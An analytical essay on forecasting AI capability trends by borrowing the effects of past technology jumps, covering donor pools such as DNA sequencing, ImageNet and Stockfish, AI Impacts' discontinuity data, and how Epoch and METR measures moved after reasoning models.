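Forecasters more often borrow information across many related series that each have their own records, such as employment in different regions. They estimate a model for the group and shrink each series' estimates toward it. Wang and Eck cite Hoogstrate and colleagues (2000), who showed that pooling improves forecasts when the gain in precision outweighs the error from treating different units as alike. They also cite Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), who used empirical Bayes shrinkage to improve forecasts for large collections of short, dissimilar series.

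The series used to fit a shared forecasting model may not even need to be similar. *Principles and algorithms for forecasting groups of time series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) shows that one model fitted to every series in a set can produce the same forecasts as separate models, without any assumption that the series are alike. Shared models have also been surprisingly accurate even for large, mixed groups.

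Evidence from shared models is weaker support for donor adjustment than it may seem. A shared model still bases each forecast on that series' own recent values, so two very different series can follow the same rule and get different forecasts. Right after a paradigm shock, those values are of little use, so the forecaster has to borrow the shock's effect from other cases, which works only if the effects are similar.

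Recent work on pooling also tends to discount shocks. Watson (2025) forecasts employment in 50 American states, industrial production in 16 European countries and inflation in 17 sectors, using a model that shrinks each series toward common parameter values and gives less weight to outliers and times of turmoil. Watson describes the results as promising, though the work is still in progress. A donor pool consists of the turbulent periods that this model discounts, although discounting them makes sense for ordinary forecasts. The latest work on transferring a shock's effect from one series to another is Wang and Eck's software paper. No study published by December 2026 appears to have measured the accuracy of such transfers over a large set of episodes.

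### Breaks too small to act on

All of this assumes the shock is large enough to need an adjustment. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, worked out how large a break must be before a forecaster should discard the older data. If the date of the break is known, the break must change the forecast by more than one standard deviation of the forecast's estimation error. This is the same trade-off as in Lin and Eck's condition. If the date is uncertain, the threshold can rise to three standard deviations, because the forecaster may discard the wrong observations.

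A standard test checks only whether the break differs from zero, so forecasters who rely on it will act too readily. When the date of the break is known, an estimated break normally counts as significant if it is 1.96 standard errors from zero. Boot and Pick's test requires about 2.65. Their test also measures the change in the forecast, so it ignores parameter changes that offset each other. For example, if a trend line drops by 4 points but then rises 4 points a year faster, the forecast for one year ahead stays the same.

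They applied the test to a standard collection of more than a hundred monthly American economic and financial series. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than the usual test indicated. Forecasts that accounted only for those breaks had a substantially lower average squared error than forecasts that accounted for every break the usual test found.

Boot and Pick's forecasts use each series' own data, so they don't test borrowing, but their result implies that searching old series for statistically significant breaks is a poor way to choose donors. The search will favour episodes in which chance exaggerated the jump, so the average jump in the pool will be too large. Choosing episodes by a documented change in technology avoids this, as long as the researcher includes changes that had little visible effect.

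### Which features went with gains

| Study | Cases | Comparison | Error measure | Result | Analogues chosen before the outcome was known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foroni and colleagues | One quarter of GDP, six indicators | Same models, no correction | Average miss, in points | 5.6 to 3.2 | No, for the quarter scored |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 21 products, 210 yearly figures | One random earlier product | Error as a share of mean sales | 69% to 53% | Pool limited to earlier products, but market size set with hindsight |
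| Green and Armstrong | Eight conflicts, 97 forecasts | Unaided experts | Share correct | 32% to 46% | Yes |
| Boot and Pick | More than 100 series | Acting on every detected break | Mean squared error | Substantially lower | No analogues used |

Adding analogues improved accuracy up to about five or six, at least for numerical forecasts. That is encouraging for AI, where a forecaster is unlikely to find many more. It is harder to find five that don't share a bias, since even the pool of 23 electronics analogues produced forecasts that were systematically too slow.

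Borrowing helped most when the forecaster's own information was poor. The conflict experts started barely above chance, and in the Covid study the correction helped most with indicators that had missed the crisis in the same way before. The correction made forecasts worse where industrial production had already registered the fall. A forecaster in the first week after a new training method therefore has more to gain from donors than one who already has several months of scores.

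The evidence on how far ahead donors remain useful comes almost entirely from one episode, but it is a reason to be wary of transferring a whole path. Adjusting for the 2008 errors improved the forecast of the level of GDP for the rest of 2020 but then predicted a slow recovery that didn't happen. This complicates the earlier conclusion that donors stay useful longer for the slope than for the jump. That conclusion holds if the donors' slope changes resemble the target's, but the Covid case shows that two shocks can have similar first effects and different later ones. A cautious forecaster could transfer a smaller fraction of the donors' slope change than of their level jump.

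None of the trials produced a reliable way to pick the best analogue in advance. Averaging a few plausible cases by a rule fixed beforehand did about as well as elaborate matching, and it is less prone to hindsight bias.

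## What followed earlier jumps in hardware and algorithms

A forecaster who wants to average a few comparable technology shocks first needs episodes with data from before and after each jump. The largest collection comes from AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether progress in AI is likely to be sudden. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, examined 38 trends, from building heights to chess program ratings.

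### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts began its investigation with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from sources including questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for submissions, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for a metric related to each suggestion and for historical data on that metric. When they described the method, they had not finished with around fifty of the suggestions.

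The team measured each jump in years of prior progress, the same unit used for J earlier. Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been gaining two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They modeled earlier progress as linear or exponential and calculated its rate from the first and last points of the trend.

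The study found 88 jumps across 38 trends that were each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Eighteen of the trends had no jump of ten years or more. Many of the jumps were in sparse or noisy series, where a large deviation isn't surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each one was a clear break from an established trend. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years.

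The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they had two jumps in total, neither large. A single AI benchmark, such as a mathematics exam, is probably more like a product feature, and a broad index, such as the ECI, is probably more like overall performance, so forecasters should expect fewer jumps on the index.

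The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the metric. For a 140-character message, the 1858 cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend set by ships. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### Whether a jump predicts faster progress

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

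The figure of 14 out of 15 makes the inference look stronger than it is, because it is the share of accelerating trends that had a jump, and a forecaster needs the share of jumps that led to an acceleration. If each of the 14 trends accelerated only once, then 14 of the 88 jumps, or about one in six, came with an acceleration. The share is higher when counted by trend, since 14 of the 20 trends with any jump also accelerated.

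Some of the association is also an artefact of the method. Suppose a metric that was gaining 1 unit a year speeds up to 11 units a year, with no jump. If the next record comes two years later, it will be 22 units higher, and AI Impacts' formula will give a jump of 20 years. The team generally waited until the third point to recognise a faster trend, so a change of slope alone usually appears first as a jump when the data are sparse.

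Some of the largest jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. In Egypt, the height of the tallest pyramid rose from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in roughly a century, and nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

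The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace attributes the size of the jump to a threshold: aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. No faster crossing is on record until 1937, so the slope was zero for the first few years after the jump. Over the whole period from 1919 to 1938, however, the record rose about 16 times as fast per year as it had under ships. Used as a donor, this case would therefore suggest slower progress than before the jump in a two-year forecast, but faster progress in a twenty-year one.

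When a jump happens because a new technology crosses a threshold, the forecaster may not need donor technologies. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that transatlantic weapons would jump in speed once rockets had the range. If the new technology has an earlier record, that record is a better guide to its future slope than the average slope of other technologies.

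### What happens to trends in general

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, picked technologies mainly because cost data existed for them, whereas AI Impacts searched for jumps. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, transistors and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every past year the data allowed, they forecast later costs from the previous five annual changes. They then compared 6,391 of these forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

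Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n is random noise. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate. Under this model a shock permanently moves the whole path, whereas under an ordinary trend line the series is expected to return to the line. With m years of past changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows in proportion to

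τ + τ²/m

The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast date, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate of progress. With five years of data, a five-year forecast has about eight times the expected squared error of a one-year forecast.

The errors grew at about this rate, although they were roughly twice as large as the formula predicted. Errors also fell as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 years to 16. If large breaks had been common, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is the best available evidence for keeping the old trend, and it includes the breaks these technologies went through.

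However, the test averages over thousands of forecasts, most of them made in years without a dramatic change, so a forecaster can't use it to decide what to do in a year with one. DNA sequencing is one of the 53 technologies, and its cost fell by 0.84 log units a year on average, with yearly noise of 0.83. Progress in a year one standard deviation from the average would have been either almost zero or about twice the usual amount. The sequencing shock fit the trend only because the error bars became very wide.

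Farmer and Lafond's method also differs from donor adjustment in what it borrows. They pool the technologies to estimate how large forecast errors tend to be, and they note that this doesn't change the central forecast for any one technology.

Farmer and Lafond's data give some indication of what follows an unusually good year. To match the observed errors, they had to assume that each year's surprise carries over into the next with a coefficient of 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between successive yearly changes. If one year brings four extra years' worth of progress, the next should bring about 1.8 extra. Estimates from the individual series put the coefficient nearer 0.25, which would halve the extra progress in the second year. Some of the correlation may come only from averaging costs over each year, and using it improved the forecasts by just a few percent. The model also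 assumes that the effect ends after one year, and they found no strong sign in the errors that it lasts longer.

Using a random walk as the baseline also changes which adjustment a forecaster should add. Its estimated rate depends only on the first and last points in the window, so once a jump equal to four years' progress enters a five-year window, the estimated rate rises to 1.8 times the old one. The baseline then already includes the whole level jump and some change in slope, so adding a donor's full slope change would count part of it twice.

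### DNA sequencing after 2007

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome since 2001. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives rounded figures of $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008, $750,000 by October 2008 and $500 in 2022. The cost fell by 42% a year until January 2008, then by 75% in the next nine months as sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

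At the old rate, a 75% fall in sequencing cost would have taken about two and a half years, so the jump looks like 1.8 years of prior progress. That estimate is too low because part of the jump is counted in the old trend. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures for the older machines end in October 2007, and the January 2008 figure comes from the new ones. Farmer and Lafond's noise estimate gives a rough upper limit, because a single yearly fall of more than about 3.5 log units would have made the noise larger than they found. The jump was probably worth between two and six years of prior progress.

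NHGRI changed how it calculates the cost of sequencing a genome in January 2008, at the same time as the jump. Its figures since then assume that scientists already have a reference genome to compare with, which reduces the amount of sequencing they need. Some of the drop in cost may therefore come from the change in definition. AI forecasters have a similar problem when a developer reports a new model's score with a different number of attempts than earlier models had.

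The slope after the jump depends on where the forecaster stops measuring:

- From late 2008 to 2013, the cost fell about 1.9 times as fast as before the jump, if we combine DataHub's figures with Farmer and Lafond's average for the whole period.
- ITIF (2018), an American think tank, gives a cost of $1,500 in 2016. From then until 2022 the cost fell at only a third of the old rate.
- Over the whole period from October 2008 to 2022, the average rate was almost exactly the old one.

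So a five-year forecast should have allowed for both a jump and a faster slope, while a fourteen-year forecast needed only the jump.

### ImageNet after AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs labelled photographs and could name five categories for each one. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won by about ten percentage points with a deep neural network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists every team's results for the first five years, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winners.

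| Year | Lowest error | Gain over previous year, in log-odds | Years ahead of the 2010–2011 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.12 | – |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.39 | 5.9 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.61 | 10 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 0.66 | 14 |

AlexNet's jump in the ImageNet contest was worth 3.7 years of prior progress, and results improved 4.6 times as fast over the next three years as they had before it. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three, four or six years, depending on whether it uses the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The group's survey counts only jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities, so AlexNet doesn't qualify.

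AlexNet's gain of 0.57 was about the same as the average gain over the next three years, 0.56. The 2012 jump was the first year of a faster pace, though it looked like a one-off at the time. A forecaster who added the jump but kept the old slope would have underestimated later results by 2.2 years of progress after one year and by almost 11 after three.

Other teams quickly copied the method. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks of the same kind, and nine of the 18 teams in the main classification contest beat AlexNet's score. The contest also grew to 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and to 36 in 2014. Some of the steeper slope therefore came from more people working on the problem. Averaging the donors would build that effect into the forecast for the target, whose field may not grow in the same way.

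These ratios are fragile because the old trend consists of two points. If the best entry of 2011 had been one percentage point worse, the jump would equal 7.9 years of the old trend instead of 3.7. The slope ratio also depends on the scale, and is 1.8 in percentage points, 4.6 in log-odds, 5.7 in log error and 22 in reciprocal error. Even when donor and target use the same scale, the choice of scale can change the forecast more than the choice of donors does.

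ImageNet has an advantage over most of the other earlier jumps because teams were still entering older methods in 2012. The best of these had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, while the trend predicted about 23.5%. AlexNet's effect is about a third larger when measured against the older methods instead of the trend. The old approach may have had little room left to improve when the new one arrived, as the long-trend view holds, but progress with the new one didn't continue at the old rate.

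Progress on ImageNet sped up after AlexNet but slowed within a few years. Measured in log-odds, it was at first 4.6 times as fast as before AlexNet, then twice as fast from 2015 to 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives an error of 5.1% for the better of two trained human labellers. Programs beat that in 2015, three years after AlexNet. The winning error was 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year for this task.

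### Chess engines after neural evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess program that searches millions of positions and scores each one. In September 2020, version 12 began using a small neural network for the scoring. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts version 12 about 130 points above version 11 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in strength into expected results. In the release notes, Stockfish's developers attribute the gain to the neural network and related tuning.

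Stockfish's developers later estimated that version 14, from mid-2021, was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, from January 2016, a gain they describe as about 80 points a year. Excluding the 130-point jump, the remaining 270 points came at about 55 a year, based on release dates in the Chess Programming Wiki. The jump was then worth about 1.7 years of prior progress. The slope ratio can't be calculated because the available figures don't separate the pace before the jump from the pace after it. If the pace had doubled after version 12, the jump would be worth 2.1 years, and if progress had stopped, it would be worth 1.3.

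AI Impacts' chess series ends in 2018, before this change. It has no jump ten years ahead of the trend, and Grace writes that it was so smooth that a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

### The donor pool

Five physical technologies from the AI Impacts survey have usable before-and-after figures. A forecaster could have known everything in this table by September 2024.

| Episode | Rate before | Level jump, in years of prior progress | Slope ratio | What the ratio covers | Ceiling |
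|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing cost, 2008 | 42% fall a year | 2 to 6 | 1.9 | First five years | None reached by 2022 |
| ImageNet error, 2012 | 0.12 log-odds a year | 3.7 | 4.6 | First three years | Close to zero error after five years |
| Stockfish rating, 2020 | About 55 Elo a year | 1.7 | Unknown | – | No fixed limit |
| Highest superconducting temperature, 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 140 | 14 | Later average | Theory had suggested about 30 K |
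| Airspeed record, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 19 | 8 | Later average, in a series ending in 1976 | No fixed limit |
| Land speed record, early jet cars | 1.8 mph a year | Under 10 | 91 | Later average | No fixed limit |
| Artificial light intensity, 1943 | 0.5% a year | About 1,000 | About 130 | 65 years | None reached |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Uneven | About 400 | 0 | About forty years | Too little demand |

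Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The 1987 jump came from a new family of ceramics, and Grace reports that the record temperature for superconductivity rose from just over 90 K to about 125 K by 1988. The record rose at roughly 80 times the old pace during that time, and at 14 times the old pace on average afterwards. Like the sequencing figures, this suggests that slope ratios are highest soon after the jump and then decline.

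The two largest jumps are the least certain. AI Impacts doesn't count the jump in light intensity as a clear break, because the earlier data are sparse. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially. On a curve that allows for this, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

Several famous episodes are missing because they lack comparable figures from before and after: hard-disk density after giant magnetoresistance (a better way of reading magnetic data), protein structure prediction after AlphaFold, and speech recognition and machine translation after deep learning. For hard disks, Farmer and Lafond give an average fall in cost of 0.58 log units a year, but a single average over the whole record can't show whether the rate changed. Leaving out AlphaFold probably makes the algorithm jumps look smaller than they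 should. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the printing press is missing because the series has only one point every fifty or hundred years.

### Why the whole pool is unusable

The average level jump in the table is about 200 years of prior progress, if we take 4 years for DNA sequencing and 5 for land speed. The median is about 12 years. For an AI index that had been gaining 8 points a year, the average would add about 1,600 points. That estimate would be unusable however much we shrank it, because it would still depend entirely on one poorly measured light source and one unprofitable ship.

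The two algorithm episodes had jumps of less than four years, while four of the six physical ones had jumps of 19 years or more. But two episodes are too few to establish that hardware changes produce larger jumps, and DNA sequencing, a hardware change, had a jump similar to those of the algorithms. In sequencing, ImageNet and Stockfish, people measured performance at least about once a year and many groups were competing to improve it, so a new method entered the record soon after it first worked. Aircraft, by contrast, improved for sixteen years before they could cross the ocean, and that progress went unrecorded.

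Slow trends also produce bigger surprises, measured in years of progress, even without a breakthrough. In Farmer and Lafond's data, yearly noise is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in log units. That noise equals 0.8 years of progress for a technology improving by 0.5 a year, but 1.8 years for one improving by 0.02 a year. The land speed ratio of 91 is an extreme case, since the record had almost stopped rising before jet cars arrived.

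Algorithmic gains may still spread faster than hardware gains. Half the classification teams passed AlexNet within a year because they could read about the method and run it on their own computers, while aircraft makers took 18 years to beat the first non-stop crossing. If this difference is real, forecasts that borrow from hardware jumps will put the change in slope too late after an algorithmic jump.

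A forecaster of AI scores in 2024 would therefore have done best to use only sequencing, ImageNet and Stockfish. Three cases is a very small sample, and ImageNet and Stockfish are not fully independent because both come from the same rise of neural networks.

### The breakthroughs nobody remembers

People suggested trends to AI Impacts because they remembered something dramatic, and the group warns that its collection is heavily skewed toward large jumps. Farmer and Lafond's broader sample also leaves out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement. A pool that a forecaster compiles from memory will be more skewed than either, because new methods that disappointed people rarely become famous.

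The resulting bias can be large. Suppose new methods bring two extra years of progress on average, with a standard deviation of two years, and measurement adds noise with the same standard deviation. If people remember only the episodes that measured at least four years, those episodes will have a measured average of 5.7 years and a true average of 3.8. Noise therefore accounts for about half of the excess over two years. The rest is real but doesn't apply to the next new method, whose expected effect is still two years. If the remembered episodes serve as donors, their mean effect is 2.8 times the target's, well past the factor of two at which full transfer does harm however large the pool.

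A fair pool would include innovations that sounded just as important at the time and moved the trend little or not at all. AI Impacts found several:

- **Penicillin and syphilis.** American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in broad use, and neither deaths nor cases show a ten-year jump. An earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.
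- **Breech-loading rifles.** Other guns of the time could already fire about as fast.
- **Whitney's cotton gin.** It may have been 10 to 25 years ahead on cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it.
- **Radio and optical fibre.** The product of bandwidth and distance, a standard measure of communication systems, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015 through several changes of technology.

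The communications trend is the clearest example of new paradigms continuing an old curve, as proponents of the long-trend view expect to happen in AI. But "no jump" here means no jump of ten years or more. By that standard AlexNet was also a null case, although it put the contest 14 years ahead of its trend within three years. A forecaster who adds null cases to a pool should therefore measure their effects rather than record them as zero. The cases here also don't include any machine-learning method that researchers heralded and then dropped, which is the kind of null case an AI forecaster needs most.

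The survey allows a rough estimate of the correction. Of 38 trends that people thought likely to contain a jump, 20 did. If the other 18 had effects near zero, the average over the 20 with jumps would be about 1.9 times the average over all 38.

We can apply this to the three usable donors. One year after its jump, ImageNet was 5.9 years of progress ahead of its old trend. DNA sequencing was about 4.9 years ahead, using the middle of its range, and Stockfish about 1.7, if its pace didn't change. The average is 4.2 years, and the variance of that average is about 1.6. Without selection bias, the donors easily pass Lin and Eck's condition, since the squared average is more than ten times the variance, and the best fraction to transfer is about 0.9. If selection has inflated the average by a factor of 1.9, the true mean effect is only 2.2 years. Transferring the full 4.2 would then be slightly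 worse than ignoring the donors, with a risk of 5.6 against 4.9, while transferring half of it would cut the risk to 0.4. (These figures leave out the target's own variation.)

The correction should probably be smaller for the level jump than for the slope. A forecaster in September 2024 already knew that o1's first scores were far above the old trend, so innovations that never produced a jump were no longer a fair comparison for the level jump. The relevant failures were those that began with an impressive result and then stalled, such as the *Great Eastern* and the first telegraph cable. The cable worked for about a month and had no working successor for eight years. None of the three usable donors stalled like this, so the pool's slope ratios of 1.9 and 4.6 are probably too high.

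## How AI capability curves moved after reasoning models

As of December 2026, developers have been releasing reasoning models for more than two years, so forecasters can measure the shock effect they had to guess in September 2024. On the ECI, scores jumped and then climbed faster than before. The estimated size of both changes depends on which older models forecasters use to fit the old trend.

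### Three estimates of the same shock

In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the best Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score over time, using models from December 2021 onwards. The pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024.

A later page from Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line through the 13 reasoning models that led the field when they came out, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises 14 points a year. The line through ten leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6 points a year.

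On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6, a level jump of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4. The jump therefore equaled 0.7 years of prior progress, less than for any of the three usable donors. The slope ratio was 2.2, between DNA sequencing's 1.9 and ImageNet's 4.6.

But five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-preview. A line through the five earlier ones, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises only 2.3 points a year.

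| Models that define the old trend | Old pace | New pace | Level jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading models from December 2021 to the break | 8.3 | 15.5 | None, because the lines must meet | 1.9 |
| Leading non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Leading models, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 6.2 |

The old pace in the first row is high partly because it includes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which added 7 points in a year. The third row starts just after that step and covers a period of slow progress. The jump equals 0.7 years of prior progress in the second row and 3.5 years in the third. A forecaster who uses reasoning models as a donor for some future shock could therefore defend a slope ratio of either 2 or 6.

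### Why the break appears in April 2024

An April 2024 break is puzzling because the first reasoning model came out that September, which Epoch's 90% interval for the date (March 2023 to August 2024) excludes. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, since the two joined lines outperform a single line in about 80% to 90% of resampled data sets, depending on how heavily the test penalises extra parameters.

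The date is early largely because the lines have to meet. Joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line has to start early enough to reach the higher scores of September. Epoch's later, separate lines show how large this effect can be. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

One date in the December data also looks wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro is listed with a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 release date, but Epoch's later page gives the May version 127.2 and the September version 132.7. Correcting this point moves the best break only to about the start of May. Two separate lines that split on 12 September fit the corrected data slightly better than the joined lines, with about 9% less squared error and the same number of parameters.

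Part of the early acceleration was probably real, though. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by only 1.4 points. Over the next eleven months, the best score among models that don't write out long chains of reasoning rose by 10 points, or about 11 a year, so these models had also begun to improve faster.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within a few months of each other: they used more reinforcement learning after the main training run, used more computing power at answer time, and trained models to reason at length. The shock therefore combined several methods, and no single release date marks its start. Anyone who uses this shock as a donor should check how much the estimated effect changes if the start date is April instead of September.

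### Eight curves and four measures

The April 2026 report is the most careful study of the break. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
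- a line that may bend once, if the data justify it
- a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, predicted all later observations, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, a horizon Epoch chose in advance.

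Epoch's main conclusions held across four versions of the data. One version used only models that set a record on release, another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values. One of the daily versions interpolated between records, which matters because developers now release models more often, and that can look like faster progress when each release counts as one point.

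Fitting separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models gave the best overall predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models jumped to a higher level and was roughly two to three times as steep. But several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well on individual measures. If progress followed such a curve all along, forecasters would have no shock effect to transfer, because there would be no jump to measure and the slope would depend on when they measured it.

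The two-line model also benefits somewhat from hindsight in this test. Fitting it requires knowing which releases belong on the second line, and Epoch adopted that distinction after reasoning models had changed the curve. A forecaster in early September 2024 could have fitted a quadratic but had no second line to extend.

### One shock with different effects

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers' recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setting. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models.

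The WeirdML result is weaker than the other three because Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The test's first forecasts also start in January 2025, when the data already included any jump from the previous September. The test could still have revealed a steeper slope, but it was poorly suited to detecting a jump.

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, also had uneven effects. It scored 5.8 points higher on the ECI than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost a year's progress at the old pace. But its time horizon on METR's original task suite was 22 minutes, compared with 19 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30 for the October version, which wasn't a reasoning model. These estimates have wide error margins, but they show no immediate jump, and the time horizon's climb came with later models.

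A forecaster can't estimate one effect for "reasoning models" and add it to every benchmark forecast. If the true effect on a WeirdML-like test is close to zero, borrowing makes the forecast worse however good the donors are. A sensible rule would be to transfer more of the donors' effect to tests with checkable answers of the kind developers train on, and much less to other tests. A forecaster could have applied this rule in September 2024, because o1's training method and uneven first scores were already public.

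### The time-horizon trend and its revisions

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ho and colleagues note that METR saw a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every four months. In December 2025, Epoch fitted joined lines to the horizons and found that growth was 40% faster from October 2024. That speed-up is smaller than the one on the ECI, but its date fits the arrival of reasoning models better.

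METR has since changed the measure twice. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) acknowledged in the announcement that even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The correction therefore lowered the estimated growth rate as well as the horizons themselves. METR (2026) explains that results become more sensitive to statistical modeling choices as models fail fewer of the available tasks. A 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress at the current pace.

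That pace is now a doubling every 129 days for models since 2023, according to Globaia, whose website charts METR's data. The horizon therefore grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

Sampling error is a larger problem than either revision. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. At a doubling every 129 days, that interval covers about fifteen months of progress. By April 2026 the best estimate was roughly 17 hours, but METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours. METR's log of updates ends in May 2026, and its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon. As a result, forecasters could learn less from the time horizon about whether growth was slowing, at the point when they most needed to know.

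### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a slowdown was near. They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' main model multiplies the base and reasoning S-curves mentioned earlier. They proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. This is close to the long-trend view, except that they don't assume another paradigm will arrive. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their projection stayed close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

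The single S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But these errors are measured in minutes, so the newest models have nearly all the influence. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds more to the total than a 100% error on GPT-4's five minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally at any date. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves only on data used to fit them. METR also objects to S-curves because they look like exponentials before the slowdown, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

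The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the longest horizon lay between o3's 91 minutes and GPT-5's 137. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling is 3 to 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the fit, already had an estimated horizon above this range, and METR had published that estimate seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve by itself, but a horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026 does refute it.

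The two-part model also underestimated progress in the spring. The newest model in the fit had a horizon of 162 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 4¼ hours by April. The two-part projection was close to METR's curve at that date, so it was probably also several times too low.

Its projected plateau is harder to test, because METR has published no horizons for later models. The ECI is a reasonable substitute. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a plateau in one should appear in the other.

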